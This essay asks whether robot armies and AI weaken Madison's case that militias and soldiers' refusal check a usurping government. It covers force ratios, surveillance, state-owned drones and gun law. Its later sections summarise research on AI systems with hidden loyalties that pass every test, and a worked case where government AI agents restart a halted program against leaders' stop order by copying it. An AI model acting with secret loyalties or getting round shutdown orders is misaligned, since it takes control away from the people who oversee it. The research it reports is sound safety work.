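The memo describes the command's mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". It also orders guidance on new career fields for robotics, which suggests that the Pentagon expects to need many specialists. Hegseth named the team setting up the command Project Agincourt, because English longbowmen beat a larger army at Agincourt with a new technology. Although he was thinking of foreign wars, his example conflicts with Madison's argument, which relied on superior numbers defeating a better-equipped army.

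Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, and the Pentagon plans to consult lawmakers about its powers by the end of December. But according to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Officials could therefore carry out at least part of the reorganization without a new law, though Congress would still control the money.

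### Would a serious war still need large numbers of people?

The strongest case that an army would still need many people comes from *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 essay in the *Texas National Security Review*. The essay argues that Western governments have wrongly convinced themselves that machines can replace large numbers of soldiers. When two sides with similar technology are fighting for survival, each escalates in reply to the other until only large numbers of people can settle the war. Machines may also make wars easier to start and harder to finish, because leaders expect to lose little by fighting.

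The essay collects some embarrassing forecasts about military robots. In 2014 an American general, Robert Cone, suggested that robots could replace a quarter of the country's troops by 2030. Three years later a British analyst predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025, but it had far fewer.

The US armed forces shrank while their budget grew. In 2008, the base defence budget was roughly $480 billion and 1.5 million people were on active duty. In 2024, the request was $895 billion, with about 1.28 million on active duty. The author thinks this has left the United States dependent on weapons that it has not tested in a major war, and recalls General Matthew Ridgway's warning in the 1950s against doing things the "cheap and easy way" with ships and aircraft. Ridgway thought only large numbers of foot soldiers could fill the resulting gap on the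 ground.

These are good reasons to doubt that the United States could fight China or Russia with few soldiers. They apply less to Madison's question, because they assume an opponent with similar technology, which a militia with rifles would not have. Machines that fail against Russian jamming might work well against people who have no jammers. These doubts apply more directly if the states have machines of their own, or if the government must hold the country after defeating the militias. The failed forecasts show that predictions of this kind tend to be too early. But Ukraine received 2,000 ground robots in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, so slow progress in the past is a poor guide to the next few years.

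### What happens to Madison's premises?

Madison's limit on the size of an army no longer holds once machines need few people. Adam Smith's reasoning behind it survives in a new form, since somebody still has to produce the wealth that pays for the machines. Americans now spend about $2,650 per person on defence each year. If all of it went on $20,000 robots that needed almost no crew, the country could buy about 13 machines a year for every hundred inhabitants, where Madison had allowed one soldier. No government would spend its whole defence budget that way, but the limit is now well above one per hundred.

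An army of machines would also change the ratio of citizens to soldiers. Madison counted on half a million militiamen outnumbering federal soldiers by about seventeen to one, but half a million machines would match them one to one. Today there are around 80 million private gun owners, or 160 for every machine in the illustration. To bring that ratio down to seventeen to one, the government would need about 4.7 million machines, costing $94 billion. With one person per hundred machines, it would need only 47,000 people to run them.

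A government using robots would also lose machines while the militia lost people. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed before a seventh brought him back. No commander could have sacrificed six human crews to rescue him. A government fighting a militia could likewise accept losses that would break an army of volunteers, and buy replacements.

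Madison's belief that the public would notice a build-up holds up better, though it has a new weakness. Half a million robots would be hard to hide, because Congress would vote the money, factories would hire workers, and the machines would need depots. Citizens would be watching the number of machines, but the danger depends at least as much on the number of people per machine, which can fall without anyone building anything. Suppose a government openly buys a large fleet for use abroad, with a crew of three or four people for each robot. Years later, a software update lets one person supervise fifty robots. The government then no longer needs most of the people who used to run the fleet, even though the fleet looks the same.

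Madison also thought it incredible that the states would "continue to supply the materials" for an army that threatened them. A state can make recruiting unpopular, and its young people can decline to enlist, but it has much less control over the supply of robots. The federal government can buy them from private companies with taxes it collects itself, and a company obstructed by one state can move to another that wants the jobs. States could still hinder the work if they acted together, since a factory needs roads, power and labour. An automated force also makes the federal power to call up the Guard less important, because a President with enough machines needs the Guard less.

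Madison left the soldiers' ties to the people out of his calculation, but Theodore Sedgwick and James Burgh cared about them a great deal. Robots have no such ties, but their operators do, and as long as a human must approve each shot, somebody can refuse. But the government can choose its operators more carefully as it needs fewer of them. To find 2.5 million people, it would almost certainly need a draft, which would bring in many who disliked the government. To find 5,000, it could select one in every 260 people already on active duty.

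Automation does not affect Madison's premises about the states themselves. Their legislatures could still raise the alarm, agree on a plan and appoint officers, but they would have fewer ways to make the plan succeed.

### Why it matters that rulers need people

Several writers have recently argued that one of the main restraints on government is its need for human helpers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants, and economies need workers, so a ruler has to keep many people willing to cooperate. AI systems more capable than human experts could take over these jobs and obey a single person. A leader could then stage a coup without gathering supporters, and afterwards replace any allies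 who had helped.

"AI-Enabled Coups" does not assume that armies will install robot soldiers carelessly. One of its scenarios begins with an international crisis, in which officials hurry to buy the robots and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. Nobody involved is planning a coup, but in some circumstances the machines will carry out an illegal order. The paper also warns of secret loyalties, where someone who helps build an AI system designs it to serve him while passing every test. Madison granted that an army might be devoted to a usurper, but people would have known whom it served.

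All this depends on AI well beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025, and on armies and governments using it. Their argument is mostly about soldiers and officials refusing orders, with little about rifles or troop ratios. That makes it more worrying, because citizens could lose a protection that works even when they have no chance of beating the army in battle.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion without supposing that anyone seizes power. It argues that states look after their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and defence. As AI takes over more of this work, governments gradually have less reason to care what people want, even though each replacement may be sensible in itself. This is harder to fit into Madison's argument than a coup is, because he expected an attack on the states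 to cause general alarm, and no single event in this gradual process would do so.

The United States keeps only 0.4 percent of its people on active duty and still holds elections, so a government's need for soldiers cannot be the only thing that makes it answer to voters. It also needs very large numbers of workers and taxpayers. The need for soldiers has mostly disappeared already, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, losing the need for workers would matter more.

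In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into about a decade, and they list concentration of power among the resulting problems. Madison assumed that a military build-up would last through several elections. If armies went from three people per machine to one person per hundred machines within a few years, voters might have only one or two elections in which to react.

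In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, feared that a handful of people could run an army of drones without needing anyone else to follow their orders. He also thought that democracies had legitimate uses for such weapons, as Ukraine's defence had shown. A country might therefore need an automated force against foreign enemies and also have good reason to fear it at home.

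*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, starts from the familiar claim that guns shifted power from knights to commoners. It argues that modern weapons have also kept governments dependent on the public, because these weapons are so expensive that only a state most of its people believe in can afford enough of them. Cheap smart weapons could end this, so that a state's ability to arm itself becomes "detached from their popularity". The essay also compares robots to police recruited from a different ethnic group, such as those Bahrain's monarchy hired from abroad. It argues that robots would have even less sympathy for a crowd, and a ruler would not have to find foreigners willing to come.

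This history is shaky, since guns spread long before the vote did and the Soviet Union built enormous numbers of expensive weapons without asking its people. But the essay's prediction does not depend on what first gave ordinary people the vote. A government that needs only money and factories has less reason to please the public than one that also needs recruits. Readers of the essay mostly disputed whether robots could control a hostile population.

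### Who would still have to cooperate?

Even if an army needed only one person per hundred machines, the government would still depend on legislators to fund the army, workers to build the machines, programmers to write and update the software, and mechanics to keep the machines running. Whether these people could stop a usurper depends on how soon their refusal to cooperate would take effect.

Congress would take longer to stop an army of robots by cutting off its funding. The Federalists had relied on the rule that Congress can fund an army for no more than two years at a time. That rule works well against soldiers, who expect regular pay and may mutiny or go home without it, as unpaid officers nearly did at Newburgh in 1783. Robots need no pay, so if Congress cut off the money, the government could keep using the machines it had already bought for as long as they worked, though it would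 soon run short of new machines and spare parts.

Factory workers have the same difficulty. A strike only prevents new robots from being built. That would matter a great deal in a war like Ukraine's, where armies constantly use up machines, but hardly at all in a coup that was over in a week.

Mechanics have more immediate power, at least for now. Movement and firing loosen bolts and damage electronics, so Ukrainian crews inspect their armed robots after every mission. According to the Modern War Institute, Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of ten to twelve people inside their drone battalions, because a robot sent back to the factory is no use at the front. If those people stopped work, the battalion's ground robots would begin to fail within days. A usurper would need either loyal mechanics or enough robots to win before the robots broke down.

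Programmers could do the most damage in the shortest time, since the same software may run on thousands of machines. They also have some record of refusing. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon carried on with other companies. A programmer with enough access to disable a fleet could also hand control of it to somebody else.

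A small group can be an obstacle if every member is essential. Suppose a plan needs twenty specialists, and each has a one in ten chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty obey is only 12 percent. But if the government screens them until each has only a one in a hundred chance of refusing, the chance that all obey rises to 82 percent. A government can screen twenty people that carefully, or perhaps 5,000, but not 2.5 million.

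Refusals also matter less when the government can easily replace the people who refuse. General Xu's refusal in 1989 did not save the demonstrators in Beijing, because other officers were available. Skilled drone pilots are scarce in Ukraine, which gives them some bargaining power, but software is reducing it. Defense One reports that Swarmer's approach could let ordinary soldiers run a mission by setting its basic terms, without a highly trained pilot. Mechanics may eventually become easier to replace too. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 once companies mass-produce them. If such robots could do a mechanic's job, the government would no longer need the people whose refusal could most quickly stop its machines.

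A usurper might not need to automate the whole army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. If one person could run a hundred machines, twenty people could run two thousand. For now, though, those twenty would face more than a million regular troops and would have to persuade most of them to stay in barracks.

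## Could an automated force govern people who refuse to obey?

A usurper who had seized the capital or beaten the state militias in the field would still have to govern the country. Destroying an opponent's ability to fight takes firepower, and it ends when he has no weapons or leaders left. Frightening people into staying indoors takes a credible threat. Governing them is harder because it depends on them to pay taxes, go to work, and tell the police which neighbour is hiding explosives. Governing also has to continue every day, wherever people live. Most of the evidence on what it requires comes from counterinsurgency, in which governments fight armed rebels who hide among civilians.

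### Twenty per thousand

Planners estimate the force they need to hold a territory using a force ratio, the number of soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants. Quinlivan collected the best-known examples in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). He counted inhabitants rather than guerrillas because a government has to guard markets, roads and villages however few guerrillas there are. He quoted Richard Clutterbuck, a writer on Britain's war in Malaya, who called the idea that each guerrilla tied down ten or twelve soldiers "a dangerous illusion".

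| Case | Security forces per thousand inhabitants |
|---|---|
| US constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 |
| Police in the United States, 1993 | 2.3 |
| Indian forces in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Madison's largest possible army | 10 |
| British and local forces in Malaya, 1952 | 20 |
| British forces and police in Northern Ireland | 20 |

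Forces that used brutal methods still needed many people. Human rights groups accused Indian forces in Punjab of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, yet India deployed about 115,000 soldiers and police there.

Twenty counterinsurgents per thousand residents became a rule of thumb, and the US Army and Marine Corps included it in their counterinsurgency manual in 2006. By that rule, a country of three million people needs a force of 60,000, twice the size of Madison's army. Gibbon had thought Madison's proportion, one soldier per hundred people, was enough for a despot to rule ten million. Britain kept twice that proportion in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years and then negotiated a settlement.

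Today's United States, with 340 million people, would need 6.8 million soldiers and police, or 20 per thousand people. The active forces, the National Guard and the police together have about 2.5 million, or a little over seven per thousand, including all sailors and the soldiers stationed abroad.

Soldiers also need rest. If a fraction *f* of an army is on duty and each tour lasts *t* months, a soldier gets *t*(1 − *f*)/*f* months between tours. With a fifth of the army on duty and six-month tours, each soldier gets two years between tours. Keeping 6.8 million soldiers on duty this way would take an army of 34 million. A government could avoid much of this extra staffing by using police who live where they work, but robots need no leave, although they do need repairs.

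With human forces, the government would find it much harder to recruit 6.8 million Americans willing to control the rest by force than to pay them. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost $680 billion, less than the country spends on defence. If robots could replace them one for one, the machines would cost $136 billion at $20,000 each, and the government would need only 68,000 people, one per hundred machines. But a robot that can guard a crossroads may not be able to question a witness or tell a frightened shopkeeper from a lookout.

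### How reliable is the rule?

According to Small Wars Journal, Quinlivan concluded from 13 cases that success required twenty troops per thousand inhabitants. But in his 1995 article, he called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and noted that the results did not always amount to victory.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested such thresholds in 2011, using 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. Governments with more troops per inhabitant did somewhat better, but he found little evidence that their chances improved sharply at twenty per thousand or at any other level. Because governments send more troops where they face more resistance, the comparison may make extra troops look less useful than they are.

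The Dupuy Institute, a military research group, counted soldiers per insurgent instead. In its analysis of 83 conflicts since the Second World War, governments with more than ten soldiers for each insurgent nearly always won, and some won with fewer. If a robot counted as a soldier, half a million robots could handle up to 50,000 insurgents at that ratio, or only one in every 1,600 American gun owners. However, the ratio is partly a result of how the war is going, because a government that is winning faces fewer insurgents each year, and one that raids the wrong houses may face more.

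The examples suggest that the size of the force needed depends heavily on how many people resist. About two constables per thousand people were enough in Germany, where the population had accepted defeat. Northern Ireland had about twenty per thousand, although most of its people did not support the insurgents.

### Why mechanized armies did worse

Governments became worse at defeating insurgents during the twentieth century, even though their weapons improved enormously. The political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 to find out why. Governments routinely won in the nineteenth century, but in the twentieth they became more likely to lose or to grant at least some of the rebels' demands. Lyall and Wilson measured how mechanized each army was by its number of soldiers per vehicle, and found that more mechanized armies did worse.

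They attributed this to a loss of information. A nineteenth-century army got much of its food from the surrounding villages, so its soldiers had to deal with the inhabitants and learned who was who. A motorized army brings food from a base and passes through the villages in vehicles. Its soldiers find it harder to tell rebels from bystanders, so they punish the wrong people. Undecided villagers then have less reason to stay out of the rebellion, because staying out does not protect them.

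Railways had helped governments exceed Madison's limit by supplying larger armies. If Lyall and Wilson are right, armies also became worse at controlling a country because they no longer had to live off it.

Their second test compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division, around Tikrit, had many armoured vehicles. The 101st Airborne Division, around Mosul, had fewer vehicles, patrolled more on foot, and had more success against the insurgency. But Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home region, so the 4th Division may have had the harder job. The historical comparison has a similar problem. Over the same period, nationalism spread, rebels found foreign sponsors, and colonial powers became less willing to pay for long wars. Lyall and Wilson allowed for some of these changes, but nobody can completely separate their effects from those of mechanization.

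A later study gives some reason to doubt one part of Lyall and Wilson's explanation, that mechanized armies cannot tell rebels from civilians. If that were true, we might expect these armies to kill more civilians. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, used new data for 1989 to 2016 and found that mechanization was unrelated to the number of civilians killed. This does not refute Lyall and Wilson's finding about who won. Mechanization could also improve fighting ability and worsen information, with opposite effects on civilian deaths that cancel out.

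An automated force would be the extreme case of mechanization, with hardly any soldiers to talk to people. Lyall and Wilson's reasoning implies that it would be very bad at governing, unless machines can collect the information that soldiers on foot used to pick up.

### Can cameras replace patrols?

The best evidence that an automated force could govern people who refuse to obey comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. They identified the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought facial-recognition technology. One city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province.

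Police buy facial-recognition technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would mislead. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not what the police bought the year before. Weather that usually brought more unrest had a smaller effect where security agencies had already bought more of the technology. Similar technology bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. This is good evidence that the police systems themselves reduced unrest.

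Security agencies that bought more surveillance technology later hired fewer police, and a larger share of their new hires went into skilled desk jobs. Surveillance was therefore replacing some of the people counted in a force ratio. But the economists warn against concluding that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, adding "yet" in brackets.

These results concern a government that was already in control, with identity records to match with the faces and police to make the arrests. Facial recognition probably works mainly by frightening people, since someone who expects the police to identify him may stay home. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic lockdowns anyway. Police traced some protesters through their phones, but the government abandoned most of its restrictions within weeks.

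Watching people used to take a lot of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and some 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million. That is about 17 per thousand, close to the rule of thumb for soldiers and police. Software that can listen to calls and read messages could do much of this work with very few people. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the government still fell that autumn because its leaders and security forces did not massacre people to stop the demonstrations. An automated force could remove that restraint, so surveillance combined with armed machines is more dangerous than either alone.

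Surveillance can also fail against an enemy who prepares for it. Israel had cameras, other sensors and remote-controlled machine guns along its border with Gaza. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to disable many of the cameras and guns before its fighters broke through the border fence. Israeli soldiers monitoring the cameras had reported suspicious training in the preceding months, but their superiors misjudged what it meant and did not act on the warnings.

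Machine surveillance probably removes part of the weakness that Lyall and Wilson described. A government can use it to learn where a person went and whom he called. It is less useful for learning whether he would help the government if protected, which soldiers on patrol might find out by talking to him.

### Does a ruler need the people's consent?

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that cheap smart weapons could free states from the need for popular support, but its readers disagreed about whether such weapons would be enough to govern people who refuse to obey. One reader argued that winning a war is now easier than what follows, when an occupier must persuade people that the government is legitimate. Without that, the occupier can get very little out of a modern economy, and robots are no better than riflemen at persuading people. In this reader's view, protesters can force even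 an established government into the same position. If it shoots them, it may have to occupy its own country, and the reader guessed that governments lose such contests between 5 and 20 percent of the time.

The reply was that a ruler may stop caring about legitimacy if robots can guard the mines and turn their output into more robots and goods. The sceptic answered that no practical number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace the people around it. Another reader said this willingness looked like "a crux parameter", because the two sides otherwise agreed about how such an occupation would work.

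The sceptic also argued that a ruler who wants only resources has good reason to make a deal. The inhabitants can wreck a mine, and he can hurt the inhabitants, so both do better if he pays them for access. That would give them some political power without legitimacy. But his payment would depend on how much damage they can do, so he might offer very little if his machines could protect the mine.

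Another reply held that modern wars often need no occupation, because the attacker wants only to destroy an enemy's air defences and factories. The sceptic thought bombing could weaken a state abroad but not change who ruled it. That distinction matters less at home, where a usurper who wrecked the states' armouries and arrested their legislators would have removed his organized opponents. He would not yet govern their citizens, but he might be safe for years.

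The sceptic is right that machines cannot make people believe in a government, but he overstates how much a government needs that belief. Germany ran occupied France largely through French police and officials, many of whom cooperated for pay, out of fear, or because they saw no alternative. An occupier needs only enough helpers, and automation reduces how many are enough. The sceptic also expects popular government to survive indefinitely, because protests can always force an occupation. Protests have had mixed results, however. Nepal's prime minister resigned the day after police killed 19 protesters on 8 September 2025, but Bahrain's monarchy fired on its protesters in 2011 and is still in power.

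### Killing, work and sabotage

Replacing soldiers with machines would remove the soldiers' reluctance to kill, though not that of the ruler or his remaining helpers. It would also make his threats more believable, since nobody would expect the machines to refuse. He might therefore never have to kill most of the people around the mine, as the sceptic supposed he would. In 1982 the Syrian army killed at least 10,000 people, by most estimates, while crushing an uprising in the city of Hama, and the regime faced no comparable revolt for 29 years.

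The next uprising began in 2011. Bashar al-Assad's government killed far more people this time and drove about half the population from their homes, but it never regained the whole country. In December 2024, a rebel offensive reached Damascus in under two weeks as Assad's underpaid soldiers abandoned their positions. So mass killing can keep a ruler in power for years without restoring his control. An army of machines would not have deserted for lack of pay, so Assad's regime might have lasted longer with one.

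Some rulers already need little work from their people. Equatorial Guinea's government has lived mainly on offshore oil since the 1990s, foreign companies do much of the work, and Teodoro Obiang has been president since 1979. In the United States, by contrast, mining, including oil and gas, makes up only 1 or 2 percent of output. Americans produce about $30 trillion in goods and services a year, or roughly $80 billion a day, so if everyone stopped working, two days of lost output would exceed the $136 billion price of the robot force. A complete stoppage is unlikely, since strikers need to eat, but a usurper in 2026 could not do without these workers. One reader therefore thought the whole dispute depended on how many people would still be needed to make and deploy the machines.

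People with private guns could still do serious damage to the power grid, even if those guns were useless in battle. In April 2013, gunmen fired rifles at an electricity substation near San Jose, California, disabled 17 transformers and escaped. Gunfire at two substations in North Carolina in December 2022 cut off power to about 45,000 homes and businesses. The country has roughly 160,000 miles of high-voltage power lines, so posting three robots on every mile would take nearly all of a half-million-robot force. Drones could patrol the lines more cheaply, but they would often arrive after the damage was done.

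The essay predicted that governments might find mass protests easy to ignore, but that individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt large systems. One reader replied that superhuman AI would leave human hackers powerless. The author thought military networks might indeed become very secure, but had meant "hacking" to include physical methods such as tapping cables.

Sabotage protects a population from its ruler much better while the economy runs on human labour than it would afterwards. A ruler who needs people's work must let millions of them into power stations, ports and repair shops, where any of them might break something. If he no longer needs their work, he can cordon off his machines and mines and expel everyone who lives nearby.

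## Could states, citizens or the machines themselves provide a new counterweight?

Madison counted on state militias to check a federal army, and the army's own soldiers might also refuse orders. Automation weakens both checks. States or citizens might restore the first by owning military machines themselves, and designers might restore the second by building machines that refuse unlawful orders.

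### What a governor may own

The Constitution forbids a state to "keep Troops, or Ships of War in time of Peace" unless Congress consents, but states may keep a militia. The Heritage Foundation's *The Troops, Ships of War, Compact, and Invasion Clause* describes how courts have distinguished troops from militia. In 1879 the Illinois Supreme Court described troops as soldiers "whose sole occupation is war or service" and militiamen as citizens who trained for military duty but otherwise went about their business.

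That test depends on how people spend their time, so it fits machines badly. Suppose fifty part-time volunteers look after a state's thousand armed robots. The volunteers are militia by the Illinois test. The robots are on hand all year, like a standing army, but they have no occupation. The state could argue that they are just weapons, which states have always owned. The Articles of Confederation, reprinted in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 10, Clause 3*, required every state to keep "a due number of field pieces" (mobile cannon) in public stores.

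The federal government could reply that warships are machines too, and the Constitution restricts them by name. Justice Joseph Story thought a state's army or navy might alarm its neighbours, and a large robot fleet surely would. The Heritage Foundation mentions a narrower reading of "Ships of War" that covers only vessels able to project power abroad. If judges read "Troops" similarly, a governor might lawfully own robots that guard bridges at home but not robots that could fight in another state, even though Madison expected the states to come to each other's aid.

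Congress has consented to the National Guard, which is acquiring drones quickly. Arizona will receive eight large Gray Eagle 25M drones by September 2027 and four more by the end of 2029, according to *Arizona Guard first to field Gray Eagle 25M drone* (Terrill, 2026). The Guard wants a drone company in each of its eight infantry divisions, and Congress has paid for three so far. States also buy smaller models. Florida spent just over $800,000 of its own money on 48 drones, or about $17,000 each, according to National Guard Magazine's *Drone Awakening* (2026). Florida's Guard officers wanted them for combat training but had to justify them to the state as useful after hurricanes.

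Guard units use many of these drones only for surveillance. In Texas, they scan the brush along the Mexican border, according to the U.S. Army's *Texas National Guard drone teams support border partners, strengthen Guard readiness*. But DVIDS's *Training Tomorrow's Battlefield* describes a Michigan infantry battalion that is preparing for drone strikes and will learn to arm drones.

None of this gives a governor an independent force, because a federal call-up would put the operators under the President's command. Florida might claim the right to keep drones it had paid for, but it would need new people to fly them. The President can also pressure a state without a call-up. Under the U.S. Code's *Forfeiture of Federal benefits*, he may cut off money and other aid to a state's Guard if the state fails to comply with federal rules for the Guard.

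A state defense force would be harder for the federal government to take from a governor. Federal law lets each state organize one in addition to its National Guard, for use within the state's borders, and forbids the federal government to call or draft the force into the armed forces. These forces are made up of volunteers, and most are small. The Georgia State Defense Force, which serves under the governor, has set up a drone unit to help in emergencies. Federal gun law exempts state agencies from its ban on new machine guns, so a governor could arm such a force much more heavily than citizens can arm themselves.

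The protection is limited, however. Individual volunteers can still be conscripted in an ordinary draft. In *Perpich*, the Supreme Court said that a President might still be able to call out state defense forces as militia, but it did not decide the point. Congress could also repeal the law.

Money is a smaller obstacle. The Pentagon plans to buy as many as 300,000 small drones by 2028, according to National Guard Magazine, and hopes to pay $5,000 or less for each. If every state bought as many as Florida did, they would have 2,400 in total, and the federal government would have 125 times as many. But at $5,000 each, the states could match the federal purchase for $1.5 billion, an average of $30 million per state. Most could afford that if they thought it urgent.

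### Would the machines obey the governor?

A governor could own a fleet of machines and still be unable to use it. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) study how a government might lose control of computing it lawfully commands. They say a ruler has effective control only if he can see accurately what is happening, send an instruction that the system accepts as genuine, have it carried out in time, and check the result with evidence that does not come entirely from the system.

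Their worked example has five AI agents running a government's computers just after civilian leaders have stopped a dangerous program. No agent can then restart the program alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups can. In one case, the agent that schedules work labels the program critical and makes a standby copy. The stop order does not cover the copy, because the copy was made after the order went out. Another agent, which keeps critical services running, then starts it. Both agents act within their permissions. Giving the leaders better information and a secure way to repeat their order does not solve the problem, because the agents can restart the program each time. The leaders also need the power to prevent a restart.

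Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand, ran no experiment, and make no claim about politics. They had national governments in mind, but a governor would need the same four kinds of control, and the federal government could attack any of them. For example, it could order a supplier to cancel the governor's login. The governor would still own the robots, and they would still be in the state's depot, but they would not follow the governor's orders.

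President Eisenhower's 1957 call-up of the Arkansas Guard to protect the nine students at Little Rock worked because thousands of guardsmen accepted his orders in place of Governor Faubus's. Control of machines would depend on who holds the passwords and encryption keys. If the federal government holds them, it can take over a state's fleet without persuading anyone. If only the governor holds them, a lawful call-up might fail even when the public and the courts support it. Eisenhower's would have failed if the Arkansas Guard had been machines and Faubus had held the only keys.

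Suppliers create a similar dependence. *Washington Guard Advances Counter-Drone Capabilities* (Siemandel, 2026) describes equipment for detecting and stopping drones that Washington State's Guard received from one private company, Anduril. Anduril probably has federal contracts to protect, so it could be a problem for a governor even if it did not favour the President. A supplier can also limit where a force uses drones it already has. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea so that its drones could attack Russian ships, and he refused.

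Sahoo and Shenk suggest a useful test. For each way that control might fail, there should be some route to the machines that the opponent cannot block, although different failures may need different routes. A state could store spare parts, run its software on its own computers, and use radio links that work without GPS, which the federal government operates. Buying from several companies would help only if they used different cloud providers and different chips.

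This would be easiest with simple drones that a person flies from nearby. Oregon's Guard has developed prototypes with 3D-printed parts that cost $2,000 to $5,000, including the ground controls, according to National Guard Magazine. These drones need pilots but little outside computing, while an autonomous fleet needs few people but depends much more on software and whoever supplies it. States that want independence would therefore do better with many volunteers and simple machines, which is closer to Madison's militia than a robot army.

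### Orwell's rule

George Orwell gave the best-known reason for thinking that citizens could arm themselves against a powerful state. In his essay *You and the Atomic Bomb* (October 1945), he argued that ordinary people have a chance when weapons are cheap and simple, and that expensive, complicated weapons favour despotism. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons. Muskets, rifles and hand grenades he considered democratic, and he noted that people could make a musket almost anywhere. He expected the atomic bomb to concentrate power in two or three enormous states.

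Orwell oversimplifies the history, since muskets did not quickly weaken Europe's kings. But he wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", a condition many people omit when they repeat his rule.

Small drones look like a democratic weapon because they are cheap and easy to learn to fly. The Army's old Shadow drone cost about $300,000, plus $1.6 million for its ground station and support equipment, and its operators took a 15-week course. National Guard Magazine reports that soldiers can learn to fly the new small models in days. Ukraine's military credits drones with killing about 33,000 Russian soldiers in December 2025. That figure is hard to check, but cheap drones have clearly done enormous damage to a large army.

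They could also damage an automated force. Take the $20,000 ground robot of the earlier illustration, and suppose that citizens attack it with $2,000 drones. If a fraction *p* of the drones destroy a robot, the citizens spend $2,000/*p* for each robot they destroy:

| Drones that destroy a robot | Cost to the citizens per robot |
|---|---|
| One in four | $8,000 |
| One in ten | $20,000 |
| One in twenty | $40,000 |

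If citizens succeed more than one time in ten, they spend less than the government loses. Russian drones defeated Ukraine's 28 armed robots, which shows that ground robots are vulnerable to attack from the air.

But the government can lower the success rate by jamming the drones' radio links, and the table shows how much depends on that rate. Drone pilots can get around some jamming. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block, and some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch. These workarounds make the weapon a little more expensive and complicated, and so, by Orwell's rule, a little less democratic. The government can also afford to lose equipment worth more than what it destroys. It could replace half a million robots for about 1 percent of a year's defence spending, although factories would take time to build them.

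An advantage in drones can be brief, as it was for the rebels in Myanmar. In late 2023 rebel armies there used cheap commercial drones to drop thousands of bombs on army posts, and they captured much of the north of Shan State. But the military government could buy more drones than the rebels could. It bought Chinese drones and jammers, drafted more soldiers, and in 2025 retook several towns. Drones do not explain the whole reversal, because China had also put pressure on the rebels to stop fighting.

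A drone is also harder to keep ready than a musket. A farmer could leave his musket above the fireplace for twenty years and expect it to fire. A drone's battery decays, and crews in Ukraine keep changing radio frequencies and software because the enemy learns to jam them. Citizens can print frames at home but not motors or chips, many of which come from China through ports that the federal government controls. An armed public would need an organization to run workshops, hold regular practice and share what worked last week, and a government preparing to seize power would look for that organization.

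### Does the Second Amendment protect armed robots?

Dan Terzian argued in *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms* (2013) that a robot can count as one of the "arms" that the Second Amendment protects. Some judges and scholars had assumed that the amendment covers only weapons a person can carry by hand, but Terzian found little constitutional basis for that requirement. He thought robotic weapons were not yet protected but could become so.

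Whether the Second Amendment protects armed robots may depend on how many people buy them. In *Heller*, the Supreme Court said the right to bear arms covers weapons in common use for lawful purposes, but not "dangerous and unusual" ones. If Congress bans armed robots before many people own them, they will never become common, and their rarity will seem to justify the ban. If companies sell a million first, a ban will be much harder to defend. This is an odd way to settle a constitutional right, because it rewards whichever side acts sooner.

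Weaver (2022), in *Everything Is Not Terminator Ai and Autonomous Weapons Under the Second Amendment*, expects civilians to want armed machines, because so much military technology has reached the consumer market. He imagines home security systems that identify a threat before using force, and personal drones that guard their owners outdoors. These would fit the Court's emphasis on self-defence fairly well, but machines designed to guard a home or a person would be of little use for attacking a robot army.

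Weapons that would be useful against an army have weaker legal support. A 2018 federal law forbids people to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, and other laws require owners to register bombs and grenades. Courts are unlikely to strike down all of these laws. David Williams's complaint about household guns, that the law protects the weapons that matter least for resisting a tyrant, would probably apply to robots as well.

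There are good reasons for these laws. In August 2018 drones carrying explosives blew up near a parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. In November 2024 federal agents arrested a man in Nashville and accused him of preparing to fly a drone with explosives into an electricity substation. Suppose a tenth of American gun owners, about 8 million people, had armed drones, and one in a hundred thousand of them used his to commit murder each year. That would mean eighty attackers a year, many of whom could strike from miles away and escape. The public would face these attacks every year in exchange for protection it might never need.

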